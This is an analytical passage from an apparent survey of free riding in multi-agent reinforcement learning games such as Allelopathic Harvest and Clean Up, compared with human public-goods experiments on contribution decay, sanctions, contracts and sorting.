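An agent has a selfish reason to zap a neighbour, whether or not the neighbour plants, because removing it for 200 steps leaves more ripe berries for the agent that fired. The group loses whatever planting the removed agent would have done. When Köster and colleagues added walls that divided the map into four quarters, agents had less room to avoid each other and zapped more. They report how often agents zapped but not whom, so their results don't show whether agents that planted were zapped less often than agents that didn't.

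### Why a full monoculture would last

Köster and colleagues also argue mathematically that a full monoculture is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every plant is yellow, and one agent that prefers red replants a small share *d* of the field. Let F be the ripening rate for a colour with a given share, and let *t* be the value of a red berry to this agent compared with a yellow one. The agent gains *t* × F(*d*) from red berries, but the yellow rate falls from F(1) to F(1 − *d*). Replanting doesn't pay if

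*t* < [F(1) − F(1 − *d*)] ÷ F(*d*)

Under the cubic rule, with *d* at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.271 ÷ 0.001, or 271. Red berries would have to be worth 271 times as much as yellow ones, but in most of the experiments a favourite berry is worth only twice as much. An agent that already prefers yellow has even less reason to replant, because replanting would take time and make its preferred berries scarcer.

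The argument depends on defining defection as lowering the monoculture fraction. An agent that never plants doesn't lower it and so counts as a cooperator, although it is a free rider by the definition Köster and colleagues use elsewhere. The proof therefore shows that a finished monoculture would last, but not that any agent has a reason to help finish one.

With five colours, Köster and colleagues count at least 11 stable outcomes: the even mix, five partial monocultures at about 0.58 and five full monocultures. This fits the experiments, in which groups kept a monoculture if they started with one but rarely reached one from a mixed field.

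### Whether free riding causes the shortfall

Data on how much each agent planted and ate would help show that free riders hold a group back. Köster and colleagues report planting by the whole population and by taste group, but they don't count the agents that never plant. The monoculture fraction can't supply the missing data because it depends on the colour mix, which stays the same if a free rider joins the group. They wanted a measure of coordination with this property.

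Suppose two groups both reach 0.58 with 260 replantings. In one, each of the 24 agents replants about 11 plants and then stops. In the other, 12 agents replant about 22 each and the other 12 only eat. Both groups have the same shortfall, but only the second has free riders.

The difference in berries eaten between the first and third settings doesn't measure free riding either, because even a perfectly cooperative group would eat less if it started with five colours than if it started with a finished field. It would have to spend time planting, and its berries would ripen slowly until the planting had progressed.

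The agents also still had plants to recolour. At 0.58, about 288 plants have other colours. If these are evenly spread, an agent has about 23 of them in view at any time.

Impatience is a more serious alternative explanation. The agents' discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away is worth less than 1% as much as an immediate one. At a monoculture fraction of 0.58, the cubic rule implies that one more plant of the main colour raises the supply of ripe berries by about 1%. If the agents share the supply equally, the planter also eats about 1% more. With this discount factor, all future eating at a steady rate is worth about as much as 100 steps of eating now, so a 1% rise is worth about one step. That may be less than the agent loses by walking to the plant instead of eating. An agent that gave full weight to another 4,000 steps would value the same rise at 40 steps of eating and might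 well keep planting out of self-interest.

Planting is still a public good in this example, because the other 23 agents together gain 23 times as much as the planter. But each agent's private reason to stop planting depends heavily on how little it values the future. Köster and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing if agents that valued the future more also stopped at the same point.

One could also train the agents on the group's total reward, which removes the incentive to free ride. If they then completed the monoculture, conflicting interests would be a likely cause of the original shortfall. A continued shortfall would be harder to interpret, since *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that agents trained on a shared reward did worse overall than selfish ones across its collection of games, partly because a shared reward can produce lazy agents.

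### Less planting without a decline in the public good

In the long training run with four unequal groups, total planting fell steadily, but red berries were spreading at the same time, so the decline may not be contribution decay. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents were learning to replace each other's plantings less often.

Total planting includes work that another agent will undo, so a better measure of contributions is how often agents plant the colour that is currently most common. In Köster and colleagues' comparison of group sizes, this measure was closely related to how much the group ate.

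A stable monoculture fraction also means that agents are still contributing. The field starts every episode with an even mix of berries, so a group that reaches 0.58 at the end of training must replant each time. The agents' contributions settled at a level that was too low for the group but well above zero, whereas people's contributions in Zurich were still falling in round ten.

### Punishing agents that don't plant

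Later researchers mostly used a smaller version of the game from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). As Melting Pot 2.0 describes it, this version has 16 agents, 348 plants in three colours and episodes of 2,000 steps. A plant's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of the same colour, so plants in a full monoculture ripen only three times as fast as plants in an even mix. The agents have less to gain from coordinating than under the steep rule, and the 0.58 plateau may not hold in this version.

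In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used this game to study whether agents could learn to punish usefully. Half of their agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. A first zap froze an agent for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards deducted 10 points from its score and removed it for another 25 steps.

Every agent could see a public record of who had zapped whom, and of when an agent could have zapped a neighbour but didn't. Each agent used this record to train a classifier to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent then got a small extra reward for zapping when the classifier predicted punishment, and lost twice as much for zapping when it predicted none.

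With this addition, the average monoculture fraction over 20 runs rose above 50%, and the agents earned more even after subtracting the penalty for being zapped. They zapped about as often as ordinary agents but chose different targets. Agents with the colour of free riders were more likely to be zapped than agents that had planted the most common colour. Köster and colleagues had found that zapping interfered with coordination, and this experiment suggests that this was partly because of whom agents zapped.

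Grey marks free riders. Agents start out grey and take on the colour of whatever they plant. Each berry they eat may then turn them grey again, with a probability of 1 minus the monoculture fraction. At a fraction of 0.5, an agent that plants once and then eats three berries has only a one in eight chance of still showing its colour. Many grey agents have therefore planted recently, so grey indicates recent eating as much as free riding.

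The researchers chose this rule because, in earlier trials without it, agents in a nearly complete monoculture had few opportunities to plant usefully and risked looking like free riders. To avoid this, they learned to recolour berries rapidly for the sake of their own colour. The threat of punishment was therefore encouraging work that did not benefit the group.

Most of the learning happened early in training. Later changes were small, except in one run that Vinitsky and colleagues describe as falling back to full free riding. They infer this from the mix of berry colours, but note that an even mix can also mean that agents are cancelling out each other's planting. In other runs the group settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Every agent gets a reward of 1 per berry in a blue field, whereas half of them get 2 in a red or green field.

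*Altared Environments*, a draft paper on a similar 16-agent game, goes further and rewards agents for punishing. When one agent zaps another, both lose 10 points. But if the target isn't red, because it has planted another colour or hasn't planted recently, the zapper receives 20 points. This makes punishing profitable, so agents have no reason to leave it to others.

| Condition | Colour mix halfway through an episode | Agents that weren't planting red |
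|---|---|---|
| No payment for zapping | No colour stands out | No rule to follow |
| Payment, but the agents can't see the rule | Over 95% one colour | Several |
| Payment, and an "altar" in the middle of the map displays red | Over 95% one colour | Fewer |

The second row shows why the monoculture fraction can't be used to count free riders. The group provided almost all of the public good, yet some agents still appeared to be free riding or planting the wrong colour. Some of them may have been useful earlier in the episode. Once 95% of the plants are red, there is little left to replant, but the rule still rewards agents for zapping anyone who has turned grey. Over training, agents that could see the altar punished rule-breakers increasingly often, while those that couldn't see it gradually stopped punishing.

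*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) found that a taboo on a harmless berry helped agents learn to enforce a taboo on poisonous ones. This work on arbitrary norms is less relevant here because it used a different foraging game and measured whether agents obeyed and enforced taboos, not whether they contributed to a public good.

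### Agents that learn to farm

In Allelopathic Harvest, replanting takes a single action. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which agents have to combine several kinds of work. Their world has a valuable crop, a worthless weed that crowds it out, and a wild plant that appears at random. Each year has a 20-step summer and a 20-step winter. Crops drop seeds late in summer and die at the start of winter.

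Agents can carry seeds and water to other cells and pull up weeds. In Hamon and colleagues' reward formula, a fully grown crop plant is worth 0.5, plus 0.5 for every step its cell has been wet that season. A wild plant is worth 1. The agent that harvests a crop plant gets its whole value, whoever watered it, so an agent can easily free ride by harvesting next to a hard-working neighbour.

Groups of four agents learned to farm without any instruction. They lived on wild plants at first, but as they trained, they carried more water, moved less and ate fewer wild plants, and the crop spread. Trained agents pulled up weeds in summer and spread seeds and water in winter. They learned to farm only if wild plants were scarce and they gave enough weight to the future; the successful example used a discount factor of 0.999. Impatient agents never learned to farm, which makes it more plausible that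 impatience also limits replanting in the berry game.

Hamon and colleagues gradually made wild plants scarce and then plentiful again during training. The agents took up farming when wild plants ran short and kept farming after this easier food returned. Contributions such as watering therefore rose with experience and stayed high, the opposite of the human pattern.

Farming appeared only in groups of up to about five agents, or about ten if agents kept their positions from one episode to the next. Hamon and colleagues attribute the failure of larger groups to "cheaters", agents that benefit from the crop without doing the work. This is a reasonable guess, since each farmer's share of the harvest shrinks as the group grows. But when they compared group sizes, they reported how abundant the crop was and how much the most active agent watered and weeded, not how many agents harvested crops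 they had not helped to grow. If even the most active agent does little watering, nobody is providing the public good, so the other agents have no one to free ride on.

Agents could also ruin the crop by taking too much. A plant harvested before late summer leaves no seeds, and a larger group of agents eats more. An agent that waters diligently but harvests too early could do as much damage as one that never waters. Hamon and colleagues describe the crop as a common-pool resource that overharvesting can deplete, and a remedy for free riding wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

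Hamon and colleagues explain the survival of farming in large groups by a process of copying successful agents. Agents can also protect the nine cells in and around their position, but the explanation doesn't depend on this. In a further experiment, an agent whose total reward passed an upper threshold produced a new agent with the same policy, and an agent whose reward fell below a lower threshold died. Farming then spread, and the population grew to the maximum of 32.

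Hamon and colleagues call this social learning and describe it as a firewall against cheaters. Its success is surprising because the rule copies any agent that earns enough, including a free rider. In a token-game group, copying high earners would spread free riding. The farming game may differ because farmers stay close to their crops and can harvest much of what they grow. Copying also means that a new agent starts with its parent's policy and doesn't have to discover farming by trial and error in a crowd. The larger population may therefore have succeeded because copying held back free riders, or because it removed the need to discover farming in a large group.

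## Clean Up: agents that eat apples without cleaning the river

Clean Up is a game in which apples grow in an orchard only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. Researchers can measure each agent's contribution directly by counting how much it cleans. Köster and colleagues' colour measure did not allow this in the berry game. Selfish agents tend to clean so little that few or no apples grow. It is harder to tell whether they are free riding or have never learned that cleaning makes apples grow.

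### The river and the orchard

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used a five-agent version in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and stop growing once the waste passes a threshold. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Agents can also fine each other.

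McKee and colleagues give the growth rule for their agents. On each step, an empty spot in the orchard grows an apple with probability

0.03 × (0.32 − polluted share of the river) ÷ 0.32

The chance that an apple grows is 3% when the river is clean, 1.5% when 16% of it is polluted, and zero when 32% or more is polluted. A new piece of waste appears about every other step until pollution reaches 32%. A little cleaning therefore has almost no effect. Lowering the polluted share from 32% to 31% raises the chance from zero to about 0.1%, and new waste soon cancels the improvement.

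The clean river is a public good because it speeds up apple growth throughout the orchard. The apples are not a public good, and an agent that spends a long time cleaning may come back to find that others have eaten them.

### When eating beats cleaning

McKee and colleagues also had people play the game, and drew a Schelling diagram from the results. They counted a player as a cleaner if the player cleaned on at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps, so their non-cleaners include people who cleaned a little. These are the average numbers of apples at the two ends of the diagram:

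| Other players who clean | Apples for a cleaner | Apples for a non-cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 150 | 110 |
| All four | 372 | 466 |

When everyone else cleaned, players who didn't clean collected about 93 more apples on average than those who did, but when nobody else cleaned, they collected about 40 fewer. Non-cleaners still ate some apples even when nobody cleaned, because these episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard. Which group collected more therefore depended on how many others cleaned, whereas in the token game a player always does better by keeping tokens. If the averages reflect what a player would gain by switching, a group of self-interested players should end up with some cleaners and some free riders. But the players chose for themselves whether to clean, so cleaners and non-cleaners may have differed in other ways, such as skill.

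Two further figures suggest that the dilemma was mild. A player who cleaned one step more than the group average collected about 0.97 fewer apples than the group average. Groups whose members cleaned one step more on average collected 3.69 more apples per member. If both relationships are causal, one extra step of cleaning by one of the five players lowers that player's own harvest by only about 0.04 apples (3.69 ÷ 5 − 0.97 × 4 ÷ 5 ≈ −0.04) and raises each other player's harvest by about 0.93. By comparison, a contributor in the Zurich token game loses 0.6 of each token contributed, and each of the others gains 0.4.

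Researchers have to produce the cleaning and non-cleaning agents themselves. Hughes and colleagues made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a collection of fast test games, combined agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their individual rewards. Both diagrams show that agents earn more reward by not cleaning once enough others clean. In the *SocialJax* version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so a lone cleaner gets nothing. This creates a start-up problem like the one in the berry game.

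### What selfish agents do

Hughes and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train five agents, each rewarded only for the apples it ate. The agents failed to keep the river clean enough for a good harvest.

Guo and colleagues give figures for newer algorithms. They varied how much an agent gained when another agent ate an apple, as a fraction of what it gained from eating one itself:

| Value of another agent's apple | Average return |
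|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 |
| 1 (fully shared reward) | 970 |

The selfish agents cleaned about 9 river tiles, compared with about 110 for agents with a fully shared reward. At the end of training, the selfish agents had a return of zero because there were no apples to eat, so none of them were free riding.

Agents with a fully shared reward did much worse than those that valued another agent's apple at half their own, although both cleaned about the same amount (110 and 107 tiles). The difference therefore probably came from how they picked apples. Guo and colleagues point to lazy agents, which a shared reward can produce. An agent that gets the same reward whoever picks an apple has less reason to learn to pick apples well.

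In another experiment, agents were penalised for departing from a target ratio between their own reward and the others' average. Agents whose target was equal rewards earned 51, while those whose target was for the others to get everything earned 1,411. Equality alone may be a weak reason to clean, since rewards are also equal when nobody eats.

### Ignorance or free riding

An agent that never gets an apple has no reward to learn from. To discover that cleaning helps, it has to reach the river, remove enough waste by chance, return to the orchard and eat an apple. It then has to connect the apple with the cleaning it did many steps earlier. Agents might therefore clean little because of a failure of exploration, meaning that they never tried this sequence often enough to learn its value.

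Grupen (2023) encountered this problem in a doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. Agents took so much longer to learn to clean without a direct reward that Grupen added a reward of 0.01 for cleaning. An apple is worth 100 of these rewards, so they are too small to compete with a full orchard, but they are the only reward available in an empty one. They probably helped agents get started more than they removed the temptation to free ride. Grupen attributes the delay to a lack of incentive, and does not report that agents without the added reward never learned to clean.

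Guo and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that low cleaning means free riding. They trained some agents with a value decomposition network, an algorithm that teaches agents to maximise the team's total reward. These agents had nothing to gain by leaving the work to others, yet they cleaned only about 14 tiles, hardly more than the selfish agents.

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a penalty for earning more than the others, a simple model of guilt. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts, and the group harvested far more. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. Agents that cannot learn from a delayed penalty may also have trouble learning from the delayed rewards of cleaning.

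Shared rewards remove the conflict of interest between agents, but they also make it easier to learn that cleaning helps, because an agent at the river gets a reward as soon as anyone eats an apple. Their success therefore doesn't show whether agents had failed to clean because of the conflict of interest or because the benefit of cleaning was hard to learn.

Agents that already know how to clean provide a clearer test of whether ignorance explains free riding. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained one selfish agent alongside four others that matched its cleaning, and the selfish agent learned to clean. When they put several copies of this agent in a game together and continued training, cleaning and rewards fell quickly. Ignorance can't explain the decline, because the agents had already been cleaning and eating the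 resulting apples. Cleaning had become less worthwhile because it no longer led four others to help, so each copy had an incentive to free ride.

This is the clearest case of contribution decay among agents in Clean Up, although the decay happened over further training rather than a few rounds of play. It does not show that agents which never cleaned were free riding, since Guo and colleagues' selfish agents may never have learned enough to face a choice between cleaning and leaving it to others.

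### People and agents in the same game

McKee and colleagues compared people with agents to see whether concern for reputation changes both in the same way. They recruited 120 people, who played in 24 groups of five. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and players saw only their own bar. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in each condition, and half the groups played the identifiable condition first. Players earned half a penny per point on top of a fixed £15. They could give up 4 points to fine another player 40 points.

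The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. Besides the reward for apples, these agents had a built-in motive that compared their own cleaning with the group's average:

- An agent below the average lost about 2.7 points per step for each unit of the gap.
- An agent above the average lost about 0.18 points per step for each unit.

The units come from a running score that rises by 1 whenever the agent cleans and otherwise shrinks by 3% per step. An agent that fell one unit behind lost the reward of almost three apples on every step. In the identifiable condition, agents received information about everyone's cleaning. In the anonymous condition, they received it only for agents within nine cells. After training, the researchers turned off learning and had 24 groups from each condition play seven episodes.

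McKee and colleagues call this a motive for reputation, but it also resembles conditional cooperation, since the penalty depends on what others contribute and applies whether or not anyone is watching. Conditional cooperation in Zurich pulled the average down, because people mostly gave less than they expected from others. These agents instead had good reason to clean more than the average and so raise it, because they lost 15 times as much by falling behind as by getting ahead.

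| Group average per episode | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Points earned | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Separate territories in the river (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

All four measures moved in the same direction for agents and people, and all the differences were statistically significant, but the effects differed considerably in size. Being identifiable raised cleaning by 41% among agents and 18% among people, and raised earnings by 78% among agents and 25% among people. The absolute levels aren't comparable between the two groups, because people played twice as many steps per episode, with different rates of apple growth and pollution.

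The agents predictably cleaned more, since the researchers had penalised them for falling behind. How groups divided the work is a better test, because the penalty did not directly encourage any particular division. Members' areas of the river overlapped more in the identifiable condition, though groups could instead have split it into territories.

The evidence that people took turns is weak. The turn-taking score is 0 if one member makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. Picking a member at random for each trip would give an average score of about 0.59. People scored 0.58 and 0.62, so their order was close to random in both conditions. Only the identifiable agents, at 0.75, scored clearly above the random average. The small rise among people could mean only that they shared the trips more evenly.

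McKee and colleagues estimate that turn-taking accounts for 71 of the 245 extra points that people earned when identifiable, and 124 of the 265 that agents earned. If the turn-taking score partly measures how evenly members shared the work, some of the gain attributed to turn-taking may come from more members cleaning at all.

Identifiability affects reputation, but it also lets conditional cooperators see how much others contribute and lets players aim fines at free riders. Reputation probably played some part, since people reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8). But the experiment doesn't separate these influences, and it had no purely selfish agents for comparison. Even the anonymous agents were motivated to match whatever cleaning they could see.

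People cleaned about as much in their second set of seven episodes as in their first, so contributions did not decay between sets. But the switch to a new condition may have raised contributions again, as Andreoni's restart did, and the comparison doesn't measure decline within each set.

### Partners that match cleaning

In Eccles and colleagues' experiment, the selfish agent learned to clean because its four partners responded to it. The researchers call the selfish agent an innovator and its partners imitators. An imitator is also rewarded for collecting apples, but it receives a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between its recent cleaning and the innovator's.

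The token game shows why this changes the innovator's incentives. With a marginal per capita return of 0.4, a player who contributes one token alone gets back 0.4. If four partners each respond by contributing a token, the player gets back 5 × 0.4, or 2 tokens, which makes contributing profitable for a purely selfish player.

The innovator in Clean Up learned to lead periodic trips to the river, and several imitators joined in. The group cleaned and harvested far more than a group of selfish agents. In one version, the researchers told the imitators to match the innovator's waste removal. In another, each imitator learned which of the innovator's actions helped it by estimating how much each action raised the imitator's future reward. The second version did nearly as well, so the method doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what counts as a contribution.

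Imitators must respond quickly, because the innovator can learn that its cleaning brings help only if the help arrives within the same episode. When imitators learned to act like the innovator in general, without a reward for matching its recent contributions, the group did no better than a group of selfish agents.

Eccles and colleagues argue that reciprocity also protects a group better than a shared reward, because agents trained to maximise the group's total keep cleaning for a selfish newcomer. Imitators stop cleaning if the innovator stops. But only one of the five agents in this experiment was selfish, and the imitators had reciprocity built in. Barbosa and colleagues' agents in the token game learned to respond to each other from their own earnings alone.

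### Contracts that pay for cleaning

A group can also pay its cleaners. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts. If every other agent accepts, the contract automatically transfers reward between agents during play. Agents can still choose not to clean, but they can't avoid paying those who do. In Clean Up, the contract sets a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removes, and the other agents split the payment equally.

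The Zurich token game again shows why selfish agents would agree to a contract. A player who contributes one token loses 0.6, and each of the other three gains 0.4. Suppose a contract makes each of the three pay the contributor 0.25. The contributor then gains 0.15 from the token, and so does each of the others. Each player gains by contributing, whatever the others do, and everyone is better off than without the contract. If all four contribute equally, the payments cancel out.

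Voluntary gifts don't have this effect, because once an agent has cleaned, a selfish partner has no reason to give it anything. Christoffersen and colleagues found that agents that could give each other reward on any step still got poor results.

They also prove that contracts can solve the problem completely in theory. If agents see the full state of the game, one agent makes the proposal and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome maximises the group's total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. The guarantee fails if several agents may make proposals. The result also doesn't guarantee a fair split, because the proposer can keep the whole gain by offering the others just enough to accept.

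Groups of four and eight had more trouble learning to use contracts through ordinary training, possibly because the proposer settled on poor contracts before the agents had learned how to respond to better ones. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them learn which to propose and accept. With this method, groups of two, four and eight did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents. That program is not a very strong benchmark, because the number of combined actions it must choose from grows exponentially with group size.

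A contract also gives agents an immediate reward for cleaning, so its success is compatible with both explanations of why selfish agents clean so little. The researchers had to decide which action the contract would reward. That choice is easy in Clean Up but may not be in a game where nobody knows in advance what helps the group.

In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2025) tried a method without payments. Each agent learns what it would like the others to do and suggests it to them. Training penalises agents for departing from the suggestions they receive. An agent benefits when others clean the river, whether or not it helps, so it can learn to suggest cleaning even if the group has rarely cooperated. Across four games, including a small version of Clean Up with episodes of 100 steps, the method performed about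 as well as others in which agents share much more information.

In some of these games, Jin and colleagues' method even beat agents trained with a central estimate of the group's total reward. They suggest that those agents had too little experience of successful cooperation to learn from, which is the exploration problem again. Their method assumes that agents make honest suggestions, and training pushes agents to follow them, so the results do not show that purely selfish agents would follow suggestions.

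## Groups given a permanent free rider

Groups with many free riders usually contribute little, but this doesn't show which causes the other. Free riders may discourage the rest, or members may stop contributing because the group is already failing. Experimenters can separate these explanations by adding or removing free riders. In experiments on programs, the added member can be a permanent free rider, whose behaviour the experimenter fixes in advance. In experiments on people, the added member is often someone who gave nothing in an earlier test, and who may behave differently later.

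### Direct and indirect losses

A group with a free rider directly loses the contribution that another member would have made in the same place. It also loses indirectly if other members contribute less in response.

A model with invented numbers illustrates how the two compare. Three conditional cooperators play with a fourth player who never gives anything. The cooperators follow the same rules as the group without free riders in the section on human decline. Each expects 10 tokens from the others at first, gives 80% of what they expect, and then moves their expectation halfway towards what they saw.

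In round 1, each cooperator gives 8 tokens and sees the other three players give 8, 8 and 0, an average of 5.3. Its expectation drops to 7.7, so it gives 6.1 in round 2. Its contributions keep falling by 23% per round, compared with 10% in a group of four cooperators. By round 10, it gives about 0.7 tokens instead of 3.1.

| Round | Total from four cooperators | Total from three cooperators and a free rider | Direct loss | Indirect loss |
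|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| All ten | 208.4 | 95.6 | 52.1 | 60.7 |

Slightly more than half of the total loss is indirect. None of this indirect loss appears in round 1, so a single-round experiment would miss it.

The free rider matters even more if the cooperators give as much as they expect others to give. By round 10, each cooperator would be giving 1.9 tokens instead of still giving 10.

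These players respond only to the average contribution. If they could see who gave nothing and matched only each other's contributions, the free rider would cause no indirect loss.

### Selfish members in human groups

*The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* reports two experiments, with 96 and 84 people, on how others react to one uncooperative member. The first varied what participants learned about this member's contributions while controlling for the group's overall contributions. Both self-interested and prosocial participants cooperated less when one member was uncooperative. This suggests that one person giving nothing discourages people more than the same shortfall spread across several members. The model above can't reproduce this effect.

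In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) identified selfish people and conditional cooperators, then assigned them to groups with different numbers of selfish members. Groups with more selfish members did worse, both because those members contributed less and because they induced conditional cooperators to contribute less. The second effect grew with the number of selfish members.

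An earlier draft, *One Bad Apple* (2009), gives figures for 102 people. They played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. The researchers had sorted them into types on an earlier day, using a table of planned contributions like the one in Zurich. Some groups knew what types their members were and others did not. These are the average contributions in the first round:

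| Members of the group | Types unknown | Types known |
|---|---|---|
| Three selfish | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Two selfish, one conditional cooperator | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| One selfish, two conditional cooperators | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Three conditional cooperators | 9.5 | 16.0 |

Players who did not know each other's types had nothing to react to yet, so the differences in the first column can reflect only a direct loss. In the second column, the average falls from 16.0 to 9.1 when one member is selfish. If that member gave nothing and the other two still gave 16 each, the average would be 10.7. The cooperators therefore seem to have given less just because they knew a selfish person was present. However, the 16.0 average comes from only nine people, and the published paper concludes that knowing the types made no difference to its results.

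The selfish members gave nothing in 67% of their decisions over the 15 rounds, compared with 19% for conditional cooperators, so they were not permanent free riders. A member who never contributed would probably have done more damage.

Contributions also fell in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. The draft concludes that cooperators disappoint each other, and that people react more strongly to disappointments than to pleasant surprises. The estimates hardly support a difference in reaction, since a player's next contribution fell by about 0.34 tokens when others gave 5 fewer than expected and rose by about 0.27 when they gave 5 more. Disappointment among cooperators is compatible with the published finding that selfish members make cooperators give less. In the model above, contributions fall without a free rider and fall faster with one.

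The draft describes the damage from bad apples as "gradual rather than all-or-nothing", but Battu and Rahwan (2023), in *A Few Bad Apples Can Destroy the Reciprocal Nature of the Majority*, find that a few stubborn defectors are enough to destroy conditional cooperation, even when some members cooperate unconditionally. The results may differ because a stubborn defector never gives anything, while selfish participants often give something. In the model, a permanent free rider eventually brings contributions close to zero, but in round 5 the group still gives about 40% of what four cooperators would.

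Groups may be able to limit the damage by threatening to exclude people. In *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?* (2009), Kerr and colleagues found that this threat could offset the effect of a few bad apples but not of a majority. They suggest that the threat may work better in smaller groups.

### Groups sorted by generosity

Experimenters can also remove free riders by putting them in groups of their own. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (2005), Gächter and Thöni had students in St. Gallen play a single round in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.6. The students did not know that this round would affect their later groups. The researchers then ranked them by contribution and grouped the top three together, then the next three, and so on. Members learned how the groups had been formed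 and what the other two had contributed, then played ten rounds together. Sorted groups included 54 people, and random groups included 51.

| Groups | Single round before sorting | Ten rounds, sorted groups | Ten rounds, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Bottom third | 0.8 | about 8 | about 5 |
| All | 9.7 | 13.9 | 9.5 |

(The approximate figures and the overall average for the single round are calculated from the other figures.) The thirds are not equivalent in the two conditions, because Gächter and Thöni ranked the random groups afterwards by their contributions over the ten rounds. The top random groups are therefore those that contributed most, yet the sorted cooperators still gave 4.3 tokens more.

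The overall averages are the best evidence here of an indirect loss. Sorting moves free riders between groups without changing how many there are, so the average contribution would have stayed the same if people gave the same amount whoever they were with. It rose from 9.5 to 13.9 tokens, so people must have been responding to who was in their group, or to knowing who was.

Information about the others' first contributions is unlikely to explain the rise by itself, because random groups that received it did not differ significantly from random groups that didn't. Being told that their group consisted of similar people could still have reassured participants. Gächter and Thöni cite two studies suggesting that sorting also works when participants don't know about it. But they also cite an experiment in which Ockenfels and Weimann sorted people by their contributions over ten rounds and found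 no effect. Gächter and Thöni suspect that people behaved strategically in those rounds, which made their contributions a poor guide to their real preferences.

The people in the middle gave half their tokens in the single round and three quarters in sorted groups. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many of them were willing to cooperate but afraid of free riders, and lost this fear when none appeared.

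The researchers expected members of the bottom groups, who had given almost nothing at first, to free ride on each other. Instead, they gave about 8 tokens on average until the last round, when their cooperation collapsed but the median contribution in the top groups was still 20. They may have realised that they had no generous members to free ride on and would have to cooperate to earn anything. Or each may have hoped that the others were pessimistic conditional cooperators who were worth encouraging. In either case, many people who free ride once among strangers don't do so throughout a longer game.

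Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers on how groups form in social dilemmas and found that cooperators are highly sensitive to free riders, whatever the sorting method. Letting people choose their own groups did no better than having the experimenter sort them, and did not make cooperators more likely to end up together. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* describes preregistered experiments that compared selfish, prosocial and mixed groups in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Pairing prosocial people with each other also had a strong effect in these experiments.

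### When it pays to carry a free rider

Cutting back in response to a free rider can leave the contributors worse off. Suppose *k* players contribute all their tokens and the rest contribute nothing. Each contributor gets back *k* times the marginal per capita return for every token they give. If this return is more than 1 token, the contributors earn more than they would if they all stopped.

| Game | Group size | Marginal per capita return | Return per token to each contributor with one free rider |
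|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 4 | 0.4 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Gächter and Thöni | 3 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | 3 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

In the Zurich game, three contributors earn 24 tokens each despite the free rider, compared with 20 if they all stop contributing. With a second free rider, the remaining two would earn only 16 each and would do better to stop. In de Oliveira and colleagues' game, a single permanent free rider removes the cooperators' gain, because two players who give 20 tokens each get back exactly 20 each. Their groups may therefore have been more sensitive to a selfish member than larger groups, or groups with a higher return, would be.

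A player who stops contributing while the others continue still earns more, so the calculation gives players a reason to keep contributing only if they expect the others to stop when they do, or if they care about what the others earn.

### Bots that never clean

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* uses programs with fixed policies, called bots, to test agents that have trained only with each other. The agents don't learn during the test, and their score is their average reward, excluding the bots' rewards.

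One test in its seven-player version of Clean Up, the river game from the previous section, combines four trained agents with three bots that eat apples and never clean. The researchers tested three learning algorithms, each in a version trained with selfish rewards and a version in which all agents shared their rewards. They also trained a separate selfish agent directly in each test, alongside the bots.

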